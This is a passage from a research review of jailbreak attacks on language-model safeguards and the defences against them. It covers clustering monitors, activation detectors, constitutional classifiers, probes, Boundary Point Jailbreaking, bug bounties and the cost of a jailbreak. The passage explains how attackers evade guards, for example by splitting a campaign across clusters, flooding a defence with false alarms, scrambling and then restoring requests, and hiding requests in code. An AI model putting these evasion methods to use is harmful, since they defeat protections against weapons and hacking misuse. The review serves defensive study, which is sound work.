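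Six people then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, using 1,159 user identities. They could see its suspiciousness scores and how it had grouped their requests. They found that an attacker could delay a review by getting the monitor to split one campaign across neighbouring clusters. Brown and colleagues then had the monitor consult a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest. The attackers also found that ambiguous requests stayed in the monitor's memory too long and caused false alarms, so the final version removes duplicates and shows the reviewing model only the most suspicious items.

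In the exercise, the monitor also unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks more often as evidence built up across sessions, because people developing a jailbreak reuse variants of it even when they switch accounts. It caught 82% of the sessions in which attackers tried to mislead the reviewing model with fake approvals. The monitor kept changing during the exercise, so these results don't reliably measure the final version's performance. Brown and colleagues say that an attacker who works hard at disguise can still complete part of a task.

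### Clustering against automated jailbreaks

Automated attacks reuse variants of a jailbreak far more than people do, which suggests that clustering should work well against them. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*. They built their own version of Brown and colleagues' monitor around a guard model that judges single requests. Once a cluster contains five different requests, a second language model reads a sample of them. If it judges the cluster harmful, the defence blocks every later request that falls in that cluster.

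The experiments used two attacks that need only one-bit feedback: Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack by Davies and colleagues, and a version of PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting the text around a harmful request. The attacks were tested on 35 harmful requests, with budgets of 250,000 queries per request for Boundary Point Jailbreaking and 9,600 for PAIR. Most of the requests were difficult for Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which favours the defender because a long search leaves more similar queries to detect.

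Sabolić and colleagues identify three goals that a clustering defence has to meet. It has to put an attacker's requests in the same cluster, because otherwise no single cluster will look suspicious. It has to judge that cluster correctly. It also has to spare harmless users, because blocking a cluster blocks anyone whose question lands in it. They designed one attack against each goal, and all three worked. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got past the defence, first for the unmodified attacks and then for the first two of the new ones.

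| Attack | Guard alone, unmodified attack | Clustering defence, unmodified attack | Clustering defence, attack on the grouping | Clustering defence, attack on the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 77% | 0% | 97% | 100% |
| PAIR | 80% | 9% | 100% | 100% |

The adapted attacks did better against the clustering defence than the unmodified attacks had done against the guard alone. Sabolić and colleagues think the changes that defeated the clustering also made the guard more likely to pass each request, so the adapted attacks would probably have done better against the guard alone too. The difference in results therefore doesn't mean that clustering weakened the system.

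The third attack makes the defence block too many harmless requests to be practical, while harmful requests stay blocked. Even without an attack, the clustering defence blocked 3.5% of harmless requests, ten times the guard's rate of 0.35%. An attacker who sent 250 requests, or 0.1% of all traffic, raised the defence's rate by 5.2 percentage points. An attacker who always chose the busiest unblocked cluster could have raised it by 9.4 points. Because the attacker chooses the topic, they could also shut out a particular group of users.

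A defender can adjust how similar two requests must be to share a cluster. A loose standard creates large clusters that mix harmless requests with harmful ones, which raises the false-positive rate, while a strict standard leaves an attack scattered over many small clusters that nobody reviews.

The attacks did not depend on knowing the defender's settings. In the main test of the attack on the grouping, the attacker used the same embedding model as the defender, which is the worst case for the defence. With three other embedding models, the attack still succeeded on 89% to 91% of requests. Sabolić and colleagues built a second defence modelled on Clio, a system for finding patterns in how people use an AI service. This defence groups requests by their text, a written summary of them and a guard model's internal representation of them. The unmodified version of Boundary Point Jailbreaking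 never succeeded against this defence, but an adapted version succeeded on 94% of requests.

### Five moves in one contest

Sabolić and colleagues also let both sides keep improving in the contest between PAIR and the clustering defence:

| Move | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|
| PAIR attacks the guard alone | 80% |
| The defender adds clustering | 9% |
| The attacker tunes PAIR to write more varied text | About 26%, or 49% with ten times the budget |
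| The defender rewrites the guard's instructions | 0% |
| The attacker adds the attack on the grouping | 87% |

Rewriting the guard's instructions improved the defence against tuned PAIR without increasing false positives. It may also have helped a little against the last attack, which had succeeded every time before the rewrite. But the researchers tested the new instructions on only 15 requests, and the attack still succeeded on 13 of them (87%). The drop from 100% could easily be due to chance or the choice of requests. The last attack also exploited the clustering, which the defender had not changed while improving the guard.

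In all these tests, an attack counted as successful if the defence allowed a query containing the harmful request, even if no model answered it. The true jailbreak rate could therefore be lower, as with the guard tests in *Claudini*.

Sabolić and colleagues list other limits. Both their clustering defences group requests by similarity, and a defence that links users in some other way might not share these weaknesses. They built the defences by giving written instructions to general-purpose models, whereas a company might train a classifier for the task. They did not measure the delay, storage or computing that the defence would require. Their harmless requests came from public collections of chats, with borderline cases removed, so a real service would probably see more false positives. Only one of the 35 harmful requests was classed as chemical and biological misuse, and it concerned an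 illegal drug, so the results provide little evidence about chemical or biological weapons.

The defender in these tests also had no information about accounts. A company can see which account sends each query, and it can demand a payment card or close an account, which could make thousands of queries expensive. Sabolić and colleagues assume that an attacker can spread the queries over many accounts. This is a sensible precaution given how quickly account bans failed to protect image classifiers, but the study doesn't show how much those accounts would cost.

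### JBShield broken and rebuilt

JBShield examines a model's activations, whereas stateful defences examine the other requests a service receives. It raises an alarm only when it detects two signals. *Revisiting JBShield* reports an attack on this defence, a replacement for it and then another attack, all tested on one open model, Llama 3 8B.

JBShield's developers had reported that attacks adapted to it never worked. In its best setting, the new study's attack succeeded against the detector on 47 of 100 harmful requests, or 53.4% of the 88 for which the search produced a candidate prompt. JBShield can also alter the model's activations to push it back towards refusing, and with this step included the success rate fell to 30.7% of the 88. Recalibrating the detector with different numbers of example prompts did not stop the attack, which had success rates of 44% to 64% against five such versions.

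The replacement is called Representation Trajectory Verification, or RTV. It starts from the "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average activations on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. RTV measures how closely a new prompt's activations align with this direction at three layers and at each of the last five tokens. This gives 15 numbers, which the researchers call a fingerprint. The detector then asks how unusual the fingerprint is:

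M(x) = the smaller of d₁(x) and d₂(x), where dᵢ(x) = √[(f(x) − μᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (f(x) − μᵢ)].

Here f(x) is the fingerprint of prompt x, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the average fingerprints of ordinary harmless and ordinary harmful prompts. The matrix Σᵢ describes how the 15 numbers usually vary together within group i, so that rare deviations count for more. RTV flags a prompt if M(x) is above a threshold, which means the prompt resembles neither group. It lets plainly worded harmful requests through and relies on the model's safety training to refuse them.

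With the threshold set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, RTV caught all 164 prompts that the researchers had produced with the attack on JBShield. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts, it caught 81% of them.

The researchers then attacked RTV with full knowledge of its design, calibration data and threshold. The better of their two attacks succeeded on 7% of requests. It could still make the model comply, but it rarely looked normal to RTV at the same time. The attack has to weaken the refusal signal to defeat the model's safety training, but it also has to keep that signal looking ordinary in 15 places to evade RTV. JBShield created no such conflict, because an attack only had to hide one of its two signals.

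The attack on RTV took about 515 search steps on average, 13 times as many as the 40 for the attack on JBShield. This ratio depends partly on the researchers' limit of 600 steps, because most searches against RTV ran nearly that long without finding a jailbreak. Longer searches might have found more jailbreaks, though perhaps not many, since the successful searches took only 181 steps on average.

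This is the best result for a repaired defence in any of these experiments, but RTV caught 58% of ordinary PAIR prompts, compared with 77% for JBShield, and also did worse than JBShield against two other known attacks. Part of the reason is that JBShield's developers calibrate it with examples of each attack, while RTV uses none. Even so, an attacker facing RTV doesn't need to run 515 steps to produce a nonsense string, because fluent rewriting often goes undetected. The same team designed RTV and the attacks on it. Those attacks were all variants of GCG, and the researchers leave open whether RTV would withstand a different method that manipulates activations and has beaten similar detectors.

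### Defences that keep learning

In all these cases, people studied a failure and redesigned the defence. Other researchers have tried to make repair routine, so that a guard learns from each new jailbreak soon after it appears. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Rapid Response*, arguing that developers should get better at noticing and blocking new attacks instead of relying on one defence to resist them all.

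Peng and colleagues' method starts with one successful jailbreak. A language model writes about 1,000 variations that apply the same trick to other harmful requests, and the developer trains an input guard on them together with harmless prompts. The researchers tested this on six known types of jailbreak against three models, including GPT-4o. Training the guard on variations of one example of each type cut the success rate of new attacks of the same types by a factor of more than 240. For a modified version of each type, such as one that used a different cipher, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 15. The guard refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

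The researchers used modified attacks to represent attackers who respond to the repair, but they fixed these attacks in advance and did not search for a prompt that would beat the retrained guard. The experiment therefore shows that a guard can generalise from one example to closely related attacks, which is useful against people who copy jailbreaks from the internet. It provides little evidence about protection against someone who tests each new idea on the current guard. The method also relies on the developer identifying successful jailbreaks afterwards from the model's answers, so an attack that also evades this check would never become a training example.

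Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the discovery step in *AdaptiveGuard*. Their guard is a small model with 137 million parameters, so retraining it takes little compute. It measures how far each prompt lies from its training prompts, using the same kind of distance as RTV, and treats unusual prompts as possible new jailbreaks to learn from. It detected 95.5% of prompts from ten types of jailbreak, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks.

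For each type, Yang and colleagues then updated AdaptiveGuard on one detected jailbreak at a time and tested it on 50 others of the same type. AdaptiveGuard needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance, while Llama Guard, updated the same way, needed four. AdaptiveGuard also kept an F1 score of about 85% on ordinary prompts. F1 falls when a classifier misses harmful prompts or flags harmless ones. A single guard updated on all ten types in sequence blocked every test prompt of each type.

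These results are impressive, but the test was fairly easy. Each type of jailbreak applies a fixed transformation, such as encoding the text or wrapping it in a standard story, so a guard could score perfectly by blocking everything in that format. The ordinary prompts were all in plain language and would not have revealed whether the guard had started to block harmless encoded text. In the sequential test, the researchers tested the guard on each type just after it had learned that type, which does not show whether it could still stop the first type after learning the tenth. As in *Rapid Response*, the test attacks did not change in response to the updated guard.

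A guard that learns from its users may give attackers another way to influence it. Yang and colleagues updated their guard only on prompts they knew were jailbreaks. On a public service, some unusual prompts would be harmless, and an attacker could send many of them on purpose. If the guard learned to block them, honest users would have harmless prompts blocked, much as they did when Sabolić and colleagues got harmless clusters blocked. A human check before each update would reduce this risk but slow the response.

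Training an attacker and a defender together avoids the problem of fixed test attacks, at least during training, because the attacker keeps searching for inputs that beat the current defender. Adversarial training, which held up best among the image defences, works this way. Joint training also fits Jain and colleagues' finding that attacks which beat one model usually fail on another, which makes old attacks a poor substitute for attacks on the current defender.

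The main difficulty is that a model trained against one kind of attack may still fail against another. R2D2 was trained against GCG, which had access to the updated model at every step but could produce only one kind of attack, and Andriushchenko and colleagues broke the model with a different kind. Training against an attacker that writes fluent text and tries many strategies should protect against more kinds of attack. However, training has to end before release, and new attackers can still study the model after its parameters stop changing. Results from the last training round can't show how well the model will resist them, so someone who did not take part in the training has to attack the finished model.

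### Whether the rounds converge

Rounds of attack and repair are converging if each new attack achieves less than the one before, or takes much more effort. Only tests in which the attacker responds to the latest repair can show this.

| Defence after its last repair | What the last attacker knew about it | Success rate of the last attack |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight combined with a second image detector | Nothing in advance, but learned from its refusals | 95% |
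| Clustering defence with rewritten guard instructions | How the clustering worked | 87% |
| RTV | Everything | 7% |
| R2D2 | That it was sensitive to examples of the desired behaviour | 100% |
| Rapid response | Nothing, because the researchers fixed the attacks in advance | Less than a fifteenth of the rate before the repair |
| AdaptiveGuard | Nothing, because the researchers fixed the attacks in advance | 0% when trained on every available example |

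Repaired defences looked strong when the test attacks could not adapt to the repair, but attacks that could adapt usually succeeded, with RTV the only exception. One would expect this if most repairs fix the weakness that the last attack exploited and leave others open. In the five-move contest between PAIR and the clustering defence, the attack's success rate was higher at the end than at the start.

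There is also little evidence that repairs made stateful defences much harder to attack. On ten easier requests, Boundary Point Jailbreaking needed up to about 12,000 queries to beat the guard alone. The adapted version beat the clustering defence on all ten within about 3,000 queries. Designing the adapted attack took skilled work, but that work only has to be done once because others can reuse the method. The defender has to keep running the clustering, which uses computing power and wrongly blocks ten times as many requests.

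RTV is the best evidence that a repair can do more than move a weakness elsewhere, because it forces the attacker to pursue two conflicting aims. However, it defends poorly against PAIR, which shows that the weakness partly moved anyway. An outside team would need to attack RTV on several models before we could conclude that the rounds of attack and repair are converging.

Repairs can be worthwhile even if the rounds never converge, provided they come quickly. Suppose that attackers need an average of A days to break each new version of a defence, and that the developer needs R days to notice and repair the break. The system is then open to attack for this share of the time:

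R / (A + R).

If a new attack takes 30 days to develop and a repair takes one, the system is open to attack about 3% of the time. If a repair also takes 30 days, it is open half the time. A static defence is never repaired, so it stays broken once somebody breaks it. None of these experiments measured how long attacks or repairs take on a working service. *Rapid Response* suggests that a repair could be quick once a developer has found one example of the attack, but finding that example may take most of the total time.

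Peng and colleagues point out that the value of rapid response depends on how people actually misuse models. A fraudster who needs a chatbot's help every day loses it when the developer repairs the guard. But someone who wants one set of instructions for a weapon needs the defence to fail only once, so even a repair made the next morning would come too late to stop them from getting it.

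## Tests of the safeguards that companies deploy

A company cannot use a safeguard that refuses too many customers or costs too much to run. Tests of deployed systems therefore need to report refusal rates and running costs, as well as the hours, queries and dollars that a successful attack takes. This section starts with Anthropic's guard models because the company and outside testers have published results on several versions.

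### Classifiers trained from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe guard models that Anthropic trained from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about permitted and forbidden content. Under such rules, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the same research, a model may give a recipe for mustard but not for mustard gas. Training has three steps:

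1. A language model with no safety training writes requests and answers for every category in the rules, both harmful and harmless.
2. The researchers vary these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
3. The researchers add a pool of harmless text and train two classifiers on the whole collection, one for inputs and one for outputs.

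A developer who learns of a new threat can edit the rules and generate new training data, without having to collect real examples.

After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. An attacker might try to evade this classifier by having the model answer in code, so the researchers trained the input classifier to block prompts that set up a code.

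The researchers measured each layer's contribution using a sample of prompts from red-teaming, in which people try to break a system with its owner's permission. With safety training alone, about 14% of the prompts drew harmful answers. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it further to 0.5%.

The prototype that gave this protection also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. For the next version, Sharma and colleagues described many more kinds of harmless content in the rules and built the classifiers from a smaller model. That version refused 0.38 percentage points more conversations than a model without classifiers and needed 23.7% more computing. The extra refusals amount to about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, too few to rule out chance.

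When Anthropic ran 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts against the new version, 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without the classifiers. However, the test was static, and Anthropic had chosen the classifiers' thresholds partly by how they performed on its own collection of jailbreaks.

### One universal jailbreak or none

People have attacked different versions under different conditions, and later accounts sometimes run the results together.

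Sharma and colleagues tested the prototype in a private bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the flaws they find. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer all ten of a set of questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. Participants submitted 113 reports over roughly 4,700 hours. Nine of the reports succeeded on more than six questions, but none succeeded on all ten.

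Many of the best reports relied on flaws in the grading more than on flaws in the classifiers. Some participants reworded a question until it seemed innocent, and others drew out very long answers that happened to match much of the grader's checklist. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced it to a programming error that let participants see up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged a response.

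A system that refuses 44% of traffic is of little practical use, so this result could not show that a usable system would withstand attacks. Anthropic then ran a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025, probably with the later version, since that version and the demonstration both concerned chemical weapons. In total, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Four people got through all eight questions, all on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, because the second had to be changed between questions and needed parts of one answer supplied in advance. The company paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

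The demonstration lasted only a week and tested a static defence, because Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged. An automatic grader helped the attackers by telling them whether each answer was detailed enough, which a real criminal could learn only by trying the instructions. But Anthropic did not announce any prizes until the third day, so no money was on offer for the first two of the five days of resistance.

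The figures of 3,700 hours and one universal jailbreak come from the public demonstration, but Davies and colleagues cite the research paper for them. They also attribute the private bounty's $15,000 reward to the demonstration. Anthropic later wrote that "a bug bounty program" had produced one universal jailbreak, which also fits the demonstration rather than the private programme.

Both records are correct and statistically compatible. If participants in the private programme had found an average of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, they would still have had about a 28% chance of finding none in 4,700 hours. The results therefore don't show that the prototype was stronger, even though it refused far more harmless requests.

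### Repairs for two known attacks

Further testing exposed two weaknesses, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to fix in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless material, such as a large body of computer code, and has the model put them together. The input classifier never receives the request in one piece. In an obfuscation attack, the model answers in metaphors or substitute words that make sense only alongside the prompt, which the output classifier is not given.

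These disguises also make the model's answers worse. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. The researchers were worried by the difference between the two attacks because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less. Timm and colleagues cite later research in which the drop in accuracy disappears as models become more capable, so developers should not count on it.

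To fix this, the researchers replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and the answer together as the model writes. This needed about 50% more computation, so they then looked for ways to reduce it.

They first arranged two exchange classifiers in a cascade. A small one checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger one, which makes the decision. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because each only triggers a second check. Suppose the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the small one uses a third of a unit. If the small one passes on 10% of traffic, the average is 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.43 units per exchange.

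Most of that cost comes from the small classifier, so the final version replaces it with a probe, a simple formula applied to the activations that the main model computes anyway. At each token t, the probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and averages it over the last 16 tokens to get a score z̄ₜ. The averaging stops one odd word from setting off an alarm. The researchers chose the weights to minimise

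L = Σ wₜ × error(y, z̄ₜ), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ).

Here y is the label for whether the whole exchange was harmful, and both sums run over the tokens. A harmful answer may begin harmlessly, but its label applies to all of it, which is a problem for checking text as it appears. The weighting solves this by giving a token with a score of 3 about 150 times the weight of one with a score of −2. Training therefore barely penalises the probe for rating a harmless opening as harmless, but penalises it heavily for a confident false alarm.

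The researchers estimate that, for one open model, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate small classifier needs about 8 billion. The final system uses the probe to send about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, then combines both scores to make its decision. The combination works better than either part alone, apparently because the two tend to make different mistakes.

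The table compares the paper's four systems. Red-teamers tried to get answers to eight questions about the same kinds of weapons. An attack counts as serious if it got answers to at least six of them, in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

| System | Red-team queries | Serious attacks | Attacks that answered all eight | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
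| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The four complete attacks in the first row were against classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7. They are separate from the attacks by the four winners in the public demonstration, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

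The large fall in computation is clear, but the evidence of greater robustness is weaker. The first system had 13 serious attacks and the final system had one, but if both had been equally easy to break, the final system would still have had at most one of those 14 about 15% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 serious attacks in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first, and chance would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. However, Anthropic also changed the rewards and half the questions between tests, so the newer classifiers may not account for the whole difference.

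Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But their own version of the older system had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the apparent improvement came before the changes they describe.

The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak also needs qualifying. The ICLR abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* makes that claim about the cascade of two classifiers, which it calls "production-grade", while the longer paper gives that label to the version with a probe. According to a footnote in the longer paper, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result was true of its participants but a poor guide to what better-equipped attackers could do.

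### Google's probes for Gemini

Google has also put probes into its public Gemini models to look for requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which covers only inputs. The main difficulty was that a probe trained on short prompts often fails on long ones, and Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens.

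A simple probe scores each token and classifies a prompt as harmful if the average score is above zero. Suppose an attacker places a harmful passage of 100 tokens, each scoring +5, in 99,900 tokens of ordinary code, each scoring −1. The average is −0.994, so the probe classifies the prompt as harmless. Using the highest score instead would catch the passage, but it could also flag long harmless prompts, because any one of their many tokens could score high by accident.

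The researchers' compromise takes a weighted average over each stretch of 10 tokens and uses the highest average. The table compares it with three other probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to classify prompts.

| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
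| Weighted average of all tokens | 0.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 44.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| Highest 10-token average | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The chosen probe solved the length problem and caught nearly all the known jailbreaks, but it missed 42.5% of the attacks in the last column. Kramár and colleagues call that set "adaptive red teaming", although Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each story in a single attempt, without testing it on the probe first. An attacker who could adapt to the probe would probably do better. The researchers say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

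The probe that used the highest-scoring tokens missed only 3.9% of the stories, but it flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. Google could not accept that many false alarms, particularly since legitimate security work resembles hacking. When choosing thresholds, the researchers counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack. Google therefore accepted some of the weakness against stories in exchange for fewer refusals.

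As at Anthropic, the probe works best when combined with a larger model. The probe decides the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination costs about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and makes slightly fewer errors, though the difference in errors is small enough to be due to chance.

### How an automated attack gets past one-bit feedback

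In February 2026, Davies and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which automates the search for a passage that hides a harmful request from a guard. Until then, people had found all the successful attacks on Anthropic's classifiers, sometimes with the help of software.

Such a search usually stalls when the attacker learns only whether the guard blocked a request, because a strong guard blocks a slightly better passage just as it blocked the last one. The attack therefore starts with easier targets. It scrambles the harmful request until the guard often lets it through, finds passages that help with the scrambled version, and then gradually restores the original text. At an intermediate stage, one passage might get 40% of the scrambled requests past the guard and another 45%, so the attacker can tell which is better.

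Detecting such a small difference reliably would still take about 1,500 queries per passage if the attacker chose test requests at random. Most of those queries would be wasted on requests that the guard blocks or allows regardless of which passage precedes them. The attack therefore keeps only requests on which some current passages succeed and others fail. These requests are the "boundary points" in the attack's name. In a test on a simple guard, using them as well made the search about five times faster than using gradually harder targets alone.

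The researchers used the method on the classifiers protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5 and on the input classifier protecting OpenAI's GPT-5, both in November 2025. They then asked new questions about biological misuse and scored the answers against a checklist of technical details:

| | Anthropic's classifiers | OpenAI's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to develop the attack | 660,000 | 800,000 |
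| Cost of those queries | $330 | $210 |
| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 queries per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |
| Average score with extra elicitation | 68% | Not reported |
| Best score with extra elicitation | 80.4% | Not reported |

Extra elicitation means simple steps such as asking again to get a fuller answer. The averages leave out attempts that produced no answer, so an attacker's typical result would be worse. The two columns come from different sets of questions, so they do not show that OpenAI's classifier was weaker.

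Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its bounty programme's standard for a universal jailbreak. The researchers attacked Sonnet 4.5's classifiers a few days before Anthropic began its trial of the probe system on that model's traffic, so they probably beat an earlier version. They may be among the unnamed experts in Cunningham and colleagues' footnote.

The low prices cover only the queries, not the months spent developing the method. The method attacks only the guard, so the researchers added a jailbreak found by a person to stop the main model from refusing. They consider such jailbreaks much easier to find than attacks on the classifiers. UK AISI's summary of the research, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, reports that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the Institute's help. If that took four weeks of full-time work, the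 salary alone would be many times the $330. Both companies have since built defences against this attack, but neither the summary nor the paper reports how well they work.

### What account bans add to the cost

The most important caveat is that Anthropic and OpenAI had exempted the researchers' accounts from bans. Suppose that a third of the 660,000 queries triggered the guard, and that the company closed an account after 100 blocked requests. The attacker would need 2,200 accounts, which at $5 each would cost $11,000, or about 33 times as much as the queries. These numbers are only an illustration of how the price of an account could matter more than the price of a query.

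Clever wording is also less effective against a ban than against a classifier. Varied wording got an adapted version of this attack past the clustering defence that Sabolić and colleagues built, but it does not reduce the cost of new accounts. A company would have to set the threshold for a ban carefully, because security researchers, chemists and people with unusual hobbies may often trigger a guard for innocent reasons.

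Banning accounts does much less to stop an attack that already exists. Davies and colleagues found that a passage developed on very few questions also worked on new ones. Someone who obtained a finished passage could therefore use it from a single account with few blocked requests. To stop that person, the company would have to discover the passage and retrain the guard.

### Hours and dollars to a jailbreak

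Experts eventually find a jailbreak for nearly every system, so some testers report how much effort it took. The UK AI Security Institute has jailbroken every model it has tested, but across some of those models, the time its experts needed rose from 10 minutes to about 7 hours over six months. This roughly 40-fold increase is a real improvement, though people with the Institute's experience can still finish the attack in less than a working day.

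Bug bounties also give an estimate of how long it takes to break a safeguard. In the tests for *Constitutional Classifiers++*, successful attackers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four complete attacks on the oldest system, and 100 hours on the only one against the exchange classifier. These figures are self-reported and exclude people who failed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that red-teamers spent 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a complete attack. If such attacks are found at random, that result is still consistent with an average of one every 580 hours.

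How a bounty pays also affects which attacks participants find. Anthropic raised its top reward to $35,000 and paid relatively more for attacks that worked on every question, because participants could otherwise earn money from narrower ones. A bounty also misses people who do not want to deal with the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one.

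In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI compared four companies' models in dollars. They collected 67 techniques, such as role-play, false authority and encoding, from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand. They tested each attack on a few harmful requests per domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking, then ran only the promising attacks on all 72 requests.

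| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost per universal jailbreak found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

More than three-quarters of the attacks the expert built by hand were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, even though the expert had not tailored them to any of the models. A person with that experience would therefore usually need only one or two tries to find such a jailbreak.

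*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each "broke for under $300". That figure is the total spent on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one jailbreak but has to pay for all the failed attempts before it. The researchers estimated that a search that stops at the first success would cost $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. All these figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

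Neither estimate applies to biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. The announcement's claim that a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 worked "across every domain" is therefore too strong, at least for universal jailbreaks. Even the two weaker models seem to have had better protection in biology than elsewhere.

The differences between companies' safeguards matter because an attacker whom Claude refuses can try Grok. Better safeguards on one model therefore do little to prevent misuse if another equally capable model is easy to break.

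### What it means to say that a model held

FAR.AI estimates that someone using its method would have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists. This is a statistical limit that follows from the size of the search. If a share p of all possible attacks works, the chance that n random attacks all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n.

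With 1,000 failures, the researchers can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of attacks of this kind work. But their techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. There could therefore be no universal jailbreaks, or a great many that are hard to find by chance.

The limit also applies only to this kind of search. Timm and colleagues left out every attack that repeatedly queries a model and adapts to its responses, including Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because running them at this scale would cost too much. They acknowledge that these attacks can be especially effective against the strongest models. In 2025, $330 of queries could defeat Anthropic's classifiers, while in 2026 a search worth more than $14,000 might find nothing on a newer Anthropic model. The safeguards had probably improved in between, but the difference also reflects the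 very different attacks used in the two tests.

Grading errors may have made some models look more resistant to jailbreaks than they were. The researchers compared their automatic grader with human judgements and found that it missed about 24% of successful jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology. If it missed a third of the successes for every biology jailbreak, one that worked every time would score only 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The errors were probably less even than that, since an older version of Grok had ten universal biology jailbreaks by the same test. Still, the absence of universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence than it seems. The grader rarely counted a failed jailbreak as a success, so the many jailbreaks found for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are more certain than the absence of any for the other two models.

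Despite these limits, the results are good evidence that layered safeguards stop attacks that an ordinary person could assemble from public sources. In the same tests, testers also found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models. Timm and colleagues attribute this to more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview about the leaderboard, Gleave had been fairly pessimistic about such defences until recently.

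Newer models have appeared since July, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan's single-attempt success rates on these two cannot show whether either model would withstand FAR.AI's test, because an attack that works on one request may fail on the next. A model with no known universal jailbreak can still give harmful answers to someone who works on one question at a time and keeps trying.

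## Cases from public use

In public use, researchers control neither the attackers nor the response. The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had to withdraw three days after its release because of a reported jailbreak.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

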